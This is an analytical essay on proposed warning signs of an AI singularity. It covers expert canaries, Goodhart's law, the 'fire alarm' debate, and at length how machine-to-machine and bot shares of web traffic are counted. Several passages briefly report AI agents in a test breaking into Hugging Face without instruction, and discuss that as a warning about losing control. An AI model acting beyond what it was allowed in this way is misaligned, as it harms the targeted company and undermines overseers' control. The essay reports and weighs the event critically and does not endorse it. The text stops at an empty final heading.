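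*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) starts from dissatisfaction with surveys that ask experts when AI will reach some level. Such surveys don't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. The answers can also depend heavily on the wording. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by Yudkowsky, respondents who were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others, who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Projects that track AI progress measure many things without establishing which ones matter.

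In this method, researchers choose an event and ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from each milestone to any other it helps make possible. Finally, the researchers look for canaries, which are milestones that underpin many others.

In one of the paper's two examples, the event is high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, it is language models harming democracy. Suppose the experts name eight milestones for the first event, and five of them, including running a long project and learning a job from a colleague, need a dependable long-term memory. Memory would then be a canary. A widely publicized milestone with no arrows leading out of it on the map, such as winning at some game, would not be.

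Cremer and Whittlestone argue that progress often depends on a few such enabling steps. For example, training networks with many layers arguably enabled unexpectedly fast advances in image recognition, translation and speech recognition at the same time.

This is a better way to choose markers than waiting for something shocking, because it requires a mechanism and looks for signs that appear before the event. But the arrows on the map are opinions, and experts who learned the same theory may all draw the same wrong arrow. An AI system could also reach the event by a route that isn't on the map, in which case the canaries would give no warning. The method also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Its inventors call it a prototype, and its main example concerns machine ability, so it would warn of a weak singularity sooner than of a runaway one.

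To be useful as a warning, a canary also has to collapse well before AGI arrives. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed several canaries in 2020, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises. They include systems that formulate their own learning problems, AI that could replace doctors, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots now do the last of these routinely. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, asked whether there would be ample time between the canaries collapsing and AGI arriving. If there isn't, they are lagging markers.

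More recently, some AI researchers have said what would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about automated AI research, 22 of which discussed milestones. Coding ability came up eight times, and one participant's test was 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. Productivity came up three times, and one participant's milestone was AI making researchers ten times as productive. Two participants said they would watch for companies withholding their best models to gain a research advantage. That would be an important sign, but it would also make most of the other markers unreliable, because outsiders would be testing older models.

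### Goodhart's law and the chess computer

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. People usually shorten this to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers can raise them by teaching only what is in the exam.

Chess is the classic case in AI of a marker that stopped being good evidence once people aimed for it, even though the threshold stayed the same. Some people used to think that a computer could become world champion only through progress towards general intelligence, so a win would show that AGI was getting closer. This was a reasonable guess while the only good chess players were people, who can also do many other things. Then IBM set out to beat the world champion and built Deep Blue, which used specialised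 hardware to search through enormous numbers of positions. It beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess, so its win didn't show that AGI was getting closer.

People then decided that chess had been a bad test, and AI enthusiasts complained that the sceptics were moving the goalposts. Yudkowsky partly defends the sceptics, arguing that nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones where people most overestimated it. He thinks the match mostly showed that chess is surprisingly easy to play without methods that carry over to anything else. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, because its techniques were fairly general. The two board-game victories therefore had different value as evidence.

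Merely naming a marker in public can make it a target. Yudkowsky asked a conference panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on a set of puzzles about ambiguous sentences. Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky jokes that everyone knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do anything too easy.

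A marker's definition should include how the threshold may be reached as well as the threshold itself. "A program beats the world chess champion" was a weak test of general intelligence because Deep Blue, which was designed for chess, could pass it. The test would have been much better if it had required a program that nobody designed for chess to beat the champion after reading the rules.

### Will people ever agree on a warning sign?

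A marker can be good evidence without persuading anybody. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no sign of approaching AGI will ever be clear enough to produce agreement. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

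Yudkowsky thinks everyone stays calm because nobody wants to look frightened, and each person takes the others' calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He argues that AI will produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, because the smoke "is always going to be arguable".

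Experts won't necessarily see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. If people leading a field can be this wrong, people further from the work have little chance of predicting the event. Yudkowsky also noticed that leading AI scientists had named their own warning signs, such as seeing how to build AGI with their present tools or no longer finding their work difficult, but these signs would come much too late.

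Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this but objected that fire alarms don't work that way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks real alarms help because they wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise, and because someone in authority has ordered everyone out.

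Grace argues that concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each worried remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Her examples include the hole in the ozone layer, which small groups of people worried about before the official report of 1976, and the early experiments in splicing DNA, where a few scientists raised the alarm and others opposed them to the end. Neither case required everyone to agree at once. Grace concedes that social fear slows this process without stopping it.

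The public reaction to the events of 2026 partly supports each account. People have disputed the warning signs. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a technology-law scholar answered that agents don't go rogue. The scholar argued that software whose makers don't set limits will try every route to its goal, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. Mint's *AI doomsaying* suspected that the warnings were publicity ahead of the AI companies' stock-market listings. LeCun objected within days even to the Riemann proof, which people had named in advance.

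Yet people did voice concern. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, all called for a slowdown. In the September Reuters poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast. This looks like Grace's ratchet. She also predicted that concerns would tend to become signs of political allegiance, and that seems to have happened too. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, against about half of Republicans. Concern has so far produced little federal action, and President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain from it.

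Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant enough to overcome embarrassment very shortly before the end. Open alarm in 2026 therefore fits his account if AGI is close, and it fits Grace's either way. It would count against his account only if many years then passed without AGI.

Neither side should treat the polls as a marker of the singularity. They measure worry about speed and control, which a string of break-ins would also cause under gradual change, so the likelihood ratio is not much above 1. The headlines also overstate the trend. The share of Americans who think AI is harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents, chance alone can move such a figure by nearly three points either way.

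A proper test of the dispute would poll AI researchers. The forum post *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines a fire alarm as something that makes 90% of them sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on the difficulty of making AI do what people want. This is an odd yardstick, but two people could check it and get the same answer.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Engineers decided before any fire how much smoke should set one off, and someone else decided that everyone should then leave the building. People can do the same with a marker while they are calm, by writing down the threshold and how much they will change their own probability if the marker reaches it. Grace thinks this also makes caution less embarrassing, because someone who leaves when the alarm rings is only doing what they said they would do.

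## What the machine-to-machine share is supposed to show, and how to count it

The machine-to-machine share, one proposed marker of a singularity, is the share of all communication made up of messages that no person writes or reads at the time. The usual threshold is one half. The marker relies on figures like those for web traffic, where bots passed people in 2026, more than a year before the head of the internet company Cloudflare had expected, according to Fortune (2026).

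The best argument for this marker starts from the idea that societies change because their members exchange information, as when a buyer places an order, an engineer sends a drawing to a factory, or a scientist reads a colleague's result. While people write or read most of these messages, change can't happen much faster than people can follow. Once most messages pass between machines, which answer in milliseconds, human reading speed no longer limits the pace. If some of the messages also help to build better machines, which exchange still more messages, change could keep accelerating.

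### Where the argument comes from

No well-known writer on the singularity seems to have proposed that it has begun once most messages are between machines, so assessing the argument means piecing it together from people who made similar claims.

Michael Driscoll probably came closest, with his "Data Singularity". In a passage reprinted in The Reformed Broker's *Michael Driscoll on the Arrival of the Data Singularity* (2010), he wrote that humans were "being spliced out of the data-driven processes around us", and gave cargo shipments, high-frequency share trading and genetic diagnoses as examples. He argued that without people, only the costs of bandwidth, computing and storage limit these processes, and that because those costs were falling exponentially, the result is an explosion of data, including data about the data. His account includes the removal of people and the faster pace, but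 it describes growth in data, and a stock exchange can handle a million trades a second without ever designing a better computer.

Vinge contributed the idea that a network could itself become superhuman, one of his four routes in 1993. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he also asked what would follow if the internet itself became unquestionably alive and intelligent. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Signs of the Singularity*, describes two network routes. In the Internet Scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in cars, thermostats and other objects does so.

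Of Vinge's scenarios, only Digital Gaia is mainly about machines communicating with one another. In the Internet Scenario, people are part of the superhuman being, so a shrinking human share of messages is not evidence for it. Vinge thought this scenario would leave the most room to argue about whether the singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because everyday objects would behave so strangely. If he was right, we wouldn't need traffic statistics to recognize Digital Gaia, and they wouldn't settle whether the Internet Scenario had happened.

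In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) gave a reason to expect the machine share to rise. The human side of the network is limited to a few billion people however good the connections are, whereas the machine side has "a lot more headroom". But he also hoped that something like humanity could still guide progress on this route, so he did not think that being outnumbered meant losing control.

*Standardizing the Singularity*, a blog post from the American standards body ANSI, connects Vinge's networks to the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. It says that the network would need both knowledge and some kind of "awakening", which it predicts will come from AI.

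A related idea is the global brain, which Wikipedia's *Global brain* (2025) describes as a vision of a worldwide network that connects all people and their technology and increasingly acts as a brain for the planet. Peter Russell popularised the name in a 1982 book, and in 1996 Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed ways for the web to learn by strengthening the links people followed most. Such a web would learn less if people stopped using it, so the global brain literature supports the marker less than one might expect.

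Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, tried to make the idea falsifiable in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008). A superorganism is a group that behaves like a single organism, such as a bee colony, which keeps its hive at a steady temperature although no bee can do so alone. Kelly treated all connected computers as one superorganism and proposed four levels of development: manufactured, autonomous, smart and conscious.

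Kelly looked for autonomy in the pattern of network traffic rather than in who sent it. Calls on the old telephone network arrived at random, and the variations averaged out over longer periods. Internet traffic is uneven on every timescale, and he thought this might be a sign of self-government. He predicted that researchers would find more such patterns within a decade. However, traffic also looks like this when people download many small files and a few enormous ones, so the pattern is poor evidence of autonomy.

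Kelly's verdicts suggest that size and autonomy are different things. In 2008 he suspected that the network had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. Six years later, in *Technium Unbound*, Kelly (2014) placed what people had built only just above the first level and compared it to a planet-sized mushroom, although the network would have grown about twentyfold in between at the rate he gave in 2008, 66% a year. He also admitted that he didn't know what evidence of an internet-wide superintelligence would convince a sceptic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge, asked Google's Peter Norvig at a conference in 2007 whether the company had noticed anything unexpected emerging in its network, and Norvig said it hadn't.

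### Volume, independence and feedback

The marker combines three claims: that machines send most of the messages, that they communicate independently of human purposes, and that their communication helps make machines better. Counting messages cannot establish the second or third claim.

The volume of machine-to-machine messages alone shows very little about whether people or machines have more influence. A single message approving a merger can change more than a billion temperature readings do. A ship's instruments can exchange thousands of signals a minute while the captain still decides where it goes.

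Independence is harder to establish because one human instruction can set off many machine messages. In *Is Internet Becoming "Machine First"?*, Buijs describes someone asking an AI system a question. The system sends 10 agents to visit 50 websites, then turns their summaries into an answer. Suppose each step takes one message. The machines then exchange 10 instructions, 50 requests to websites, 50 replies and 10 summaries, or 120 messages in total. The person writes one message and reads one. The machine-to-machine share is 98%, although every message served one person's request. With enough fan-out, the number of machine requests that one human instruction sets off, the share can approach 100% while people remain in charge.

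The feedback claim matters most for Good's intelligence explosion, and it could be true even if the volume of machine-to-machine communication is tiny. A few hundred agents running experiments in one laboratory would add very little to world traffic. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes Vinge's account of a sudden takeoff, in which a research group tries variations on a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. That could happen whether the machine share of world communication was 5% or 95% beforehand.

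### What to count

Bytes are the easiest unit to add up, because network operators already measure them and a byte takes the same capacity whether it belongs to a film, an email or a meter reading. But the machine share by bytes depends heavily on how much video people watch. An hour of high-definition film is around 3 GB, as much as three million short emails of 1 KB each.

A request is one computer asking another for something, such as a web page or permission to log in. Requests are closer to decisions than bytes are, and companies that protect websites log them because they have to let each one through or block it. But the number of requests depends on how a page is designed, and one person opening a news article may set off a hundred requests for pictures, scripts and advertisements. The bot share also depends heavily on the kind of request. Al, in *There are now more bots than humans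 on the internet*, cites Cloudflare figures showing that bots account for 57.5% of web activity but 94% of login attempts.

Counting messages fits the argument best, since the argument is about participants who exchange them. But it's often unclear where one message ends. Ten sensor readings count as ten messages if the sensor sends them separately, but as one if it sends them together.

Another option for AI systems is to count tokens, the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Many developers charge by the token and so keep good records, and the count leaves out routine network traffic. But it also leaves out share-trading programs and every other machine that doesn't use a language model. Repetition inflates the total too. If an agent takes ten steps, adds 1,000 tokens at each and rereads everything so far, it processes 55,000 tokens to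 handle 10,000 tokens of text. Some of that text may be the model's own working, which it doesn't send to anyone.

Earlier versions of the claim mostly counted devices. Silicon Republic reported that connected devices outnumbered people in 2014, by 7.2 billion to 7.19 billion, using figures from the research arm of the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. That total included the phones people use to talk to one another. Cisco, which makes network equipment, counted machine connections separately from devices in human hands. *The Explosion of Machine-to-Machine Traffic*, from Pots and Pans by CCG, describes Cisco's forecast that machine connections would grow from fewer than 6 billion to nearly 14 billion by 2021, overtaking devices in human hands, which would grow from just over 11 billion to just over 13 billion.

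Device counts are easy to get from sales and subscriptions, but they don't measure communication. The World Economic Forum's *Internet devices will soon be talking to each other* (2017) predicted in its headline that devices would soon communicate more with each other than with humans. A forecast of the number of devices can't show that, because a water meter that reports once a day counts as much as a phone someone uses for five hours.

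Definitions from that period can also mislead anyone who applies them to AI. OECD's *Machine-to-Machine Communications* limits the term to communicating devices that "are not computers in the traditional sense". That includes a networked parking meter but excludes an AI agent running on a server, which is nearly the opposite of what someone looking for a singularity would want to count.

### A total for the whole world

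Calculating a share also requires a total, and "all communication" has no obvious boundary. The open web is the easiest part to observe because companies such as Cloudflare carry traffic for many websites and publish data on it. Web data leave out private networks, which carry bank payments, factory control signals and Driscoll's high-frequency trades. This private traffic fits the argument better than most web traffic because it directly moves money and goods, but the networks' owners rarely publish comparable figures.

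Data centres raise a different problem. One search can set off messages among many servers, and thousands of chips exchange partial results while a developer trains an AI model. Nobody writes these messages or reads them as they pass. If they count, machines have probably sent most of the world's messages for many years. The total would also depend on how engineers arrange their equipment. When an engineer moves two programs from separate servers onto one, the messages between them drop out of a count of network traffic, although the programs do the same work. Kelly's rule that anything on the internet is inside the superorganism determines which devices to include, but not which of their exchanges to count.

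Martin Hilbert and Priscila López built a worldwide denominator in a 2011 paper in *Science*, which estimated how much information people could store, communicate and compute between 1986 and 2007. They covered about 60 technologies, from paper and post to mobile phones. For each one, they combined the number of devices with the capacity of each device. They then converted all the information to its size under the best available compression, so that the same film didn't count for more if it was stored inefficiently.

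For 2007, they estimated broadcasting at about 1.9 × 10²¹ bytes and two-way telecommunication, which includes phone calls and the internet, at about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes, or about 3% of the total. Even if every phone call and web request that year had passed between machines, the machine share of all communication would have been only about 3%, because television and other broadcasts made up the rest.

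Adjusting for compression would lower the machine share further wherever machines send repetitive messages. A thermostat that reports 21 degrees every minute sends 1,440 messages a day, which compress to little more than the size of one, while a conversation between two people shrinks much less.

Hilbert and López counted the information each technology carried but did not separate out what passed between machines with no person at either end. Calculating a machine-to-machine share would still require estimating that portion for each technology. Hilbert also drew a different lesson from the growth of digital information. According to UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, he thinks people have already merged with technology and depend on it completely. If so, it makes less sense to compare how many messages people and machines send as if they were separate groups.

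A world total can't show by itself whether a singularity has begun, either. *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data* (2011), which cites the inventory, modelled the growth of the world's data with a logistic curve and concluded that there would be no explosion in the 2020s. A logistic curve always levels off, so the choice of curve all but guaranteed that conclusion.

### Who starts it, who reads it and whom it serves

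Even with a unit and a boundary, someone has to decide which exchanges count as machine-to-machine. In the sense used here, an automatic overnight backup counts. A bank computer's text to a customer about a suspicious payment does not, because a person reads it, and neither does telling a lamp to switch on, because a person gives the command.

One way to count exchanges is by who starts them, which computer logs often record. Agents make this ambiguous, though. If a person gives one instruction and an agent sends 5,000 requests, one observer can say the person started all of them and another can say the agent started all but the first. Counting by who reads the messages is more relevant to control, since people can't correct what they never see. But it is still an incomplete measure of control, because a manager can supervise a factory by reading one daily summary.

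The argument is about whose purposes the exchange serves, which is the hardest thing to count. In his talk, Kelly said that three-quarters of the energy people use goes to technology rather than directly to them, and gave the example of heating a garage for a car. But people keep cars because they want to go places, so heating the garage also serves people. If an observer traces every purpose back far enough, a backup serves its owner, spam serves the spammer and a share trade serves an investment fund. The machine share would then always be zero, which would make it useless as a marker.

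One way around this is to trace an exchange back to the last instruction a person knowingly gave, and ask whether the exchange helped carry it out. Under this rule, the July break-in at Hugging Face would count as serving no human purpose, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, even though people had set the test the agents were taking. Applying the rule to ordinary traffic would require access to people's instructions as well as the agents' logs.

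### One household, four answers

On an ordinary day, the members of a hypothetical household stream 5 GB of video on two phones, which takes 3,000 requests. They also own ten other connected devices, such as light bulbs and a thermostat. That same day they ask an AI agent to find a cheap holiday, and it fetches 5,000 web pages totalling 0.25 GB.

| Counted by | People | Machines | Machine share |
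|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 5 GB | 0.25 GB | About 5% |
| Requests | 3,000 | 5,000 | 62.5% |
| Devices | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Whose purpose the traffic serves | All of it | None | 0% |

The share of bytes differs from the share of requests because the average video request returns about 1.7 MB and the average page only 50 KB. The share of devices doesn't depend on the agent, and it would be the same if the light bulbs had been idle all day. Counting tokens would give a share near 100%, since the agent reads thousands of pages of text, the family types one sentence, and the video has no tokens.

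Small changes can move the household across the threshold without making its machines any more or less independent. If the family buys eight more smart bulbs, the device share rises to 90%. If they watch twice as much video the next day while the agent does the same amount of work, the request share falls from 62.5% to 45%, and people again make most of the requests.

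## How much communication is automated now

Bots make most of the requests for web pages on the network of Cloudflare, which publishes the most detailed data. When Cloudflare counts every kind of web request, people still make more of them than bots do. Nobody has a figure for all communication, and most published figures come from companies that sell protection against bots.

### Cloudflare's crossing

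On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had passed people online for the first time. Bots made 57.5% of requests, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks, so it can examine each request before the site receives it. More than 20% of the web is behind its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. That is a large sample, but sites that pay for protection against bots may attract more of them than other sites do. *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong*, from Botcrawl, which sells its own bot monitor, objects that Cloudflare is treating the traffic it can see as if it were the whole web.

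Cloudflare's software gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99, which estimates how likely it is that a bot sent the request, according to the *Glossary* for Cloudflare's bot-detection products. Requests that score from 1 to 29 count as bots and the rest as people, according to the *Glossary* for Radar, the public statistics site Prince was quoting. Cloudflare therefore classifies requests scoring 29 and 30 differently, although it is almost equally unsure about both.

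Bot detection can mistake a person with an unusual browser for a bot, or a bot that imitates an ordinary browser for a person. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had blocked them, and Perplexity disputed the analysis, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Prince called the classification "a bit messy".

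Only a large error could have created the majority, though. If the true split were even, Cloudflare would have had to mistake at least 15% of human requests for automated ones to get 57.5%, and more if it also missed any bots. The majority is probably real for the kind of request Cloudflare counted.

### Why the same dashboard gives two answers

By default, Radar's chart counts only requests for HTML files, which contain a web page's text and layout. Cloudflare explains that this is meant to represent traditional web traffic, so it leaves out the browser's separate requests for pictures and scripts, API calls (requests that programs make to each other for data) and "other machine-to-machine requests". The figure therefore excludes the channels engineers built for communication between machines, even though people cite it as evidence of such communication.

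The result reverses when all requests are included. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* points out that about two-thirds of traffic on the same dashboard is human with "All" selected. A commenter on Hacker News also noticed that Radar's page about bots showed 65.9% human traffic, while its page about traffic showed a bot majority.

Both figures can be right. Suppose bots open 57.5 pages for every 42.5 that people open. If each page takes a bot two requests and a person five, because people's browsers also load the pictures, bots make 115 requests and people about 213. Bots then make 35% of the requests while still opening 57.5% of the pages. Prince's wording, that bots had passed "human traffic online", was too broad for a count of pages alone.

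Much of the apparent speed also came from the choice of measure. FlowingData (2026) compared the June figure, which covers only pages, with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier, and asked whether it would be 90% next year. The earlier figure matches the share of around 30% that Cloudflare had given for all web traffic. Cloudflare (2026) added a filter for content type to the chart on 20 May, two weeks before Prince's announcement.

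*The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) gives older figures for pages alone, and they show a different pattern. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests and people made 43%, so bots of every kind made 57%. In early June, non-AI bots led people by 25 percentage points, so people made at most 37.5% of requests and bots at least 62.5%. By 2 December, people's share had recovered to 47%.

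On these figures, bots made most page requests seventeen months before the announced crossing, and their share was higher in June 2025 than in June 2026. Belson's categories (people, AI bots and other bots) may not match Radar's chart exactly, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a five-point fall in the bots' share is harder to reconcile with a sudden takeover by AI agents.

### A figure that moves with the weekend

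The bots' share in June varied by day. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) put it at about 56%, with a high of 62% during the previous week, and Hello Partner (2026) reported 57.2% on 8 June. IBM's *The web's top user?* gave a later, undated reading of 57.6%. In November, Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) still used the June figures. These readings do not suggest rapid growth after bots overtook humans.

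People's habits could produce a swing of that size. Fastly, which runs a network similar to Cloudflare's, found that crawlers work at a steady rate all day, while human traffic follows waking hours and the working week. If bots send a steady 57 requests an hour and people send 43 on a weekday but 35 on a Sunday, the bot share rises from 57% to 62% even though bot traffic hasn't changed. Comparisons between two dates are therefore more reliable when they use averages over whole weeks, preferably from the same season.

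Regional shares are even less informative about how people in a place behave. In June, bots accounted for 92.8% of requests from Gibraltar and more than three-quarters of those from Singapore and Iran. Gibraltar has roughly 40,000 residents, so a few busy servers can easily make more requests than they do. Thubron attributes such figures to hosting, routing and VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Cloudflare gets locations from another company's database, and warns that VPNs and the structure of mobile networks can make them wrong.

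The same pattern appears within countries. An analysis described by PPC Land (2026) found that Hesse leads Germany in bot traffic and North Holland leads the Netherlands, and both have far more data centres than their populations would suggest. Bots produce more traffic than people in North America, Europe and Africa, while people produce more in Asia, Oceania and South America, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These regional figures do not show how quickly the people in each region have adopted AI agents, because a quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025 came from the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which rent computers to customers who may live anywhere.

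### Who the bots are

Most of the identified bot traffic comes from programs other than agents, although Prince attributed the crossing to agents. AI bots made an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Google's main crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training, made slightly more. In the first quarter of 2026, AI crawlers made up 21.8% of bot traffic, up from 17.5% the quarter before, according to a special report that carries Cloudflare's name but is not on its main site. If that figure is right, almost four-fifths of bot traffic came from other programs, such as search crawlers, uptime monitors and tools that test stolen passwords.

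Most AI crawler requests also collect training data rather than carry out tasks for people. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% of requests were for AI training and more than 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, which leaves less than 12% for everything else. Requests made because someone had asked a chatbot a question grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but training crawlers made 32 times as many at their peak. An agent that controls an ordinary browser may not be counted as a crawler at all, so Prince's explanation could still be right, but the burden of proof is on him.

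Much of the traffic is also repetitive. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to Cloudflare's engineers, well-behaved bots often fetch pages that have not changed since their last visit, and these fetches number in the billions. A bot that fetches an unchanged page a hundred times adds a hundred requests to the traffic but gets no new information after the first.

The bot share can also rise because human traffic falls. Weiss and colleagues found that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of website had fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year, as people read AI summaries instead of visiting. A site with 100 requests from bots and 100 from people has a bot share of 50%. If the human requests fall to 60, the share rises to 62.5% with no change in bot traffic. But the decline isn't general, since Cloudflare's total traffic excluding bots grew by 19% in 2025.

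### Why other companies get different numbers

Thubron reports that Akamai, another company that carries traffic for large websites, put bots at 42% of web traffic in 2024 and called 65% of those bots malicious. Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, put bots at 51% for the same year. The nine-point gap is wide, given that both companies seem to be measuring the same thing, but it could arise without either making a mistake.

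One reason is that they have different customers. A shop with limited stock attracts programs that try to buy it all, an airline attracts programs that check fares, and a small club's website may get little but search crawlers. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against online fraud, is an extreme case. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic it saw in 2025 went to retail, streaming and media, or travel and hospitality, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Its data cover more than a quadrillion interactions but come from only about 1,200 customers, and the large count doesn't correct for an unusual set of websites.

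Each company also uses its own detection software, and a stricter threshold flags more of the same traffic as bots. Companies may also define bots differently. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* page defines bot traffic as "any non-human Internet traffic", but it can be unclear whether that includes a phone refreshing a weather forecast while its owner is asleep. One company may count the refresh as bot traffic, another may count it as a person's app, and a third may leave it out because the app makes an API call.

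Even for a single website, the share of traffic from bots can depend on what is measured. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The difference is probably due to caching, which means keeping copies of popular pages on computers near the readers. Serving a copy takes few resources, while a request for anything else has to go to the website's own servers. On Fastly's network, fewer than 9% of human requests go to a website's own servers, compared with more than 51% of bot requests. At those rates, if people and bots sent equal numbers of requests, bots would make up 85% of the requests reaching those servers.

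Wikimedia pays for this traffic, so it has a reason to complain about bots, but unlike the other companies, it doesn't sell a solution. Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default on new sites and runs a system that lets publishers charge them, and Prince has suggested that agents should make a small payment each time they access something. The June announcement also advertised that business, which helps explain why the company chose the larger of two figures on its own dashboard. This is not evidence that the numbers are false, and Cloudflare deserves credit for publishing the chart that its critics used against it.

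### Growth of 7,851%

According to Fortune, HUMAN also found that traffic from agents that act on websites, by clicking links or filling in forms, grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. After that growth, these agents still accounted for only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is itself only part of automated traffic.

Total AI-driven traffic nearly tripled over the same period, so agents' share of it rose from roughly 0.06% (1.7% divided by 80, times three) to 1.7%. Another year of growth at the same rate would make agent traffic larger than all the AI-driven traffic HUMAN saw in 2025. Products often grow this fast when they have almost no users, but they seldom sustain that rate once they have many.

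The larger categories grew much more slowly. Traffic from AI scrapers, which collect data for immediate use, grew 597%. All automated traffic, including older bots, grew about 23%, and human traffic grew about 3%. Fastly's figures cover a shorter period and only AI bots. Requests from these bots rose about 30% between January and May 2026, about 6.5 times as fast as human traffic. Fastly also reported that traffic related to Claude rose more than 555%, another large percentage published without the starting volume.

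Cloudflare expects far faster growth. Its finance chief, Thomas Seifert, told investors in August 2026 that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic in five years if current trends continue. He added that his predictions had been wrong before, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Prince has made the same forecast.

At the June split, bots made about 1.35 page requests for each one people made. For that ratio to reach 1,000 in five years, it would have to grow by a factor of about 3.75 every year. In HUMAN's data for 2025, the factor was about 1.2, and at that rate the ratio would take 37 years to reach 1,000. Even AI-driven traffic alone grew by a factor of slightly less than three. The forecast therefore assumes that automated traffic as a whole will soon grow faster than AI-driven traffic does now. That could happen if agents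 keep multiplying, but it would be a departure from the overall trend. Cloudflare also earns more if its customers prepare for such growth.

### What web requests leave out

Machines account for a smaller share of traffic when it is measured in bytes instead of requests, because people watch so much video. Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks, attributed about three-quarters of mobile data to video in 2025. If people watch all of that video, machines can't account for more than a quarter of the bytes on mobile networks. The true limit is a little higher, because some video goes from security cameras to computers and nobody watches it. Bots also download large files. Wikimedia's bandwidth for images, video and other media rose 50% from January 2024, and it blamed programs gathering training data for AI.

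IoT Analytics, a German market-research company, counted 18.5 billion connected devices at the end of 2024, excluding phones and computers, or more than two for every person alive. It expected about 21 billion a year later. The count doesn't measure how much the devices communicate, and some, such as a water meter that reports once a day, communicate very little.

Software sends a great deal of email, such as receipts, password resets, newsletters and spam, but most of it is addressed to people, so it isn't machine-to-machine communication. Email figures also tend to measure something other than automation. For example, Cloudflare classified more than 5% of the messages it analysed in 2025 as malicious, but a person can write a malicious message by hand.

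The same confusion surrounds AI-generated material. SiliconANGLE cites estimates that bots produce around 40% of Facebook posts and that AI creates 52% of articles posted online, while the music service Deezer said in April that 44% of newly uploaded songs were AI-generated. These figures measure the share of material that machines produce. A person is still at one end of the communication when someone reads the articles or plays the songs, and material that nobody reads or plays communicates very little.

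Counting traffic inside data centres would probably raise the machine share of communication more than anything else. Operators know how much data their equipment carries, but no current public total separates AI training traffic from messages that serve someone waiting for a web page.

Token counts have a similar problem. A company's total combines conversations with people, files read by agents, and the models' intermediate reasoning. Without a breakdown, a rise in the total doesn't show that agents are exchanging more messages.

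### Agents that write to each other

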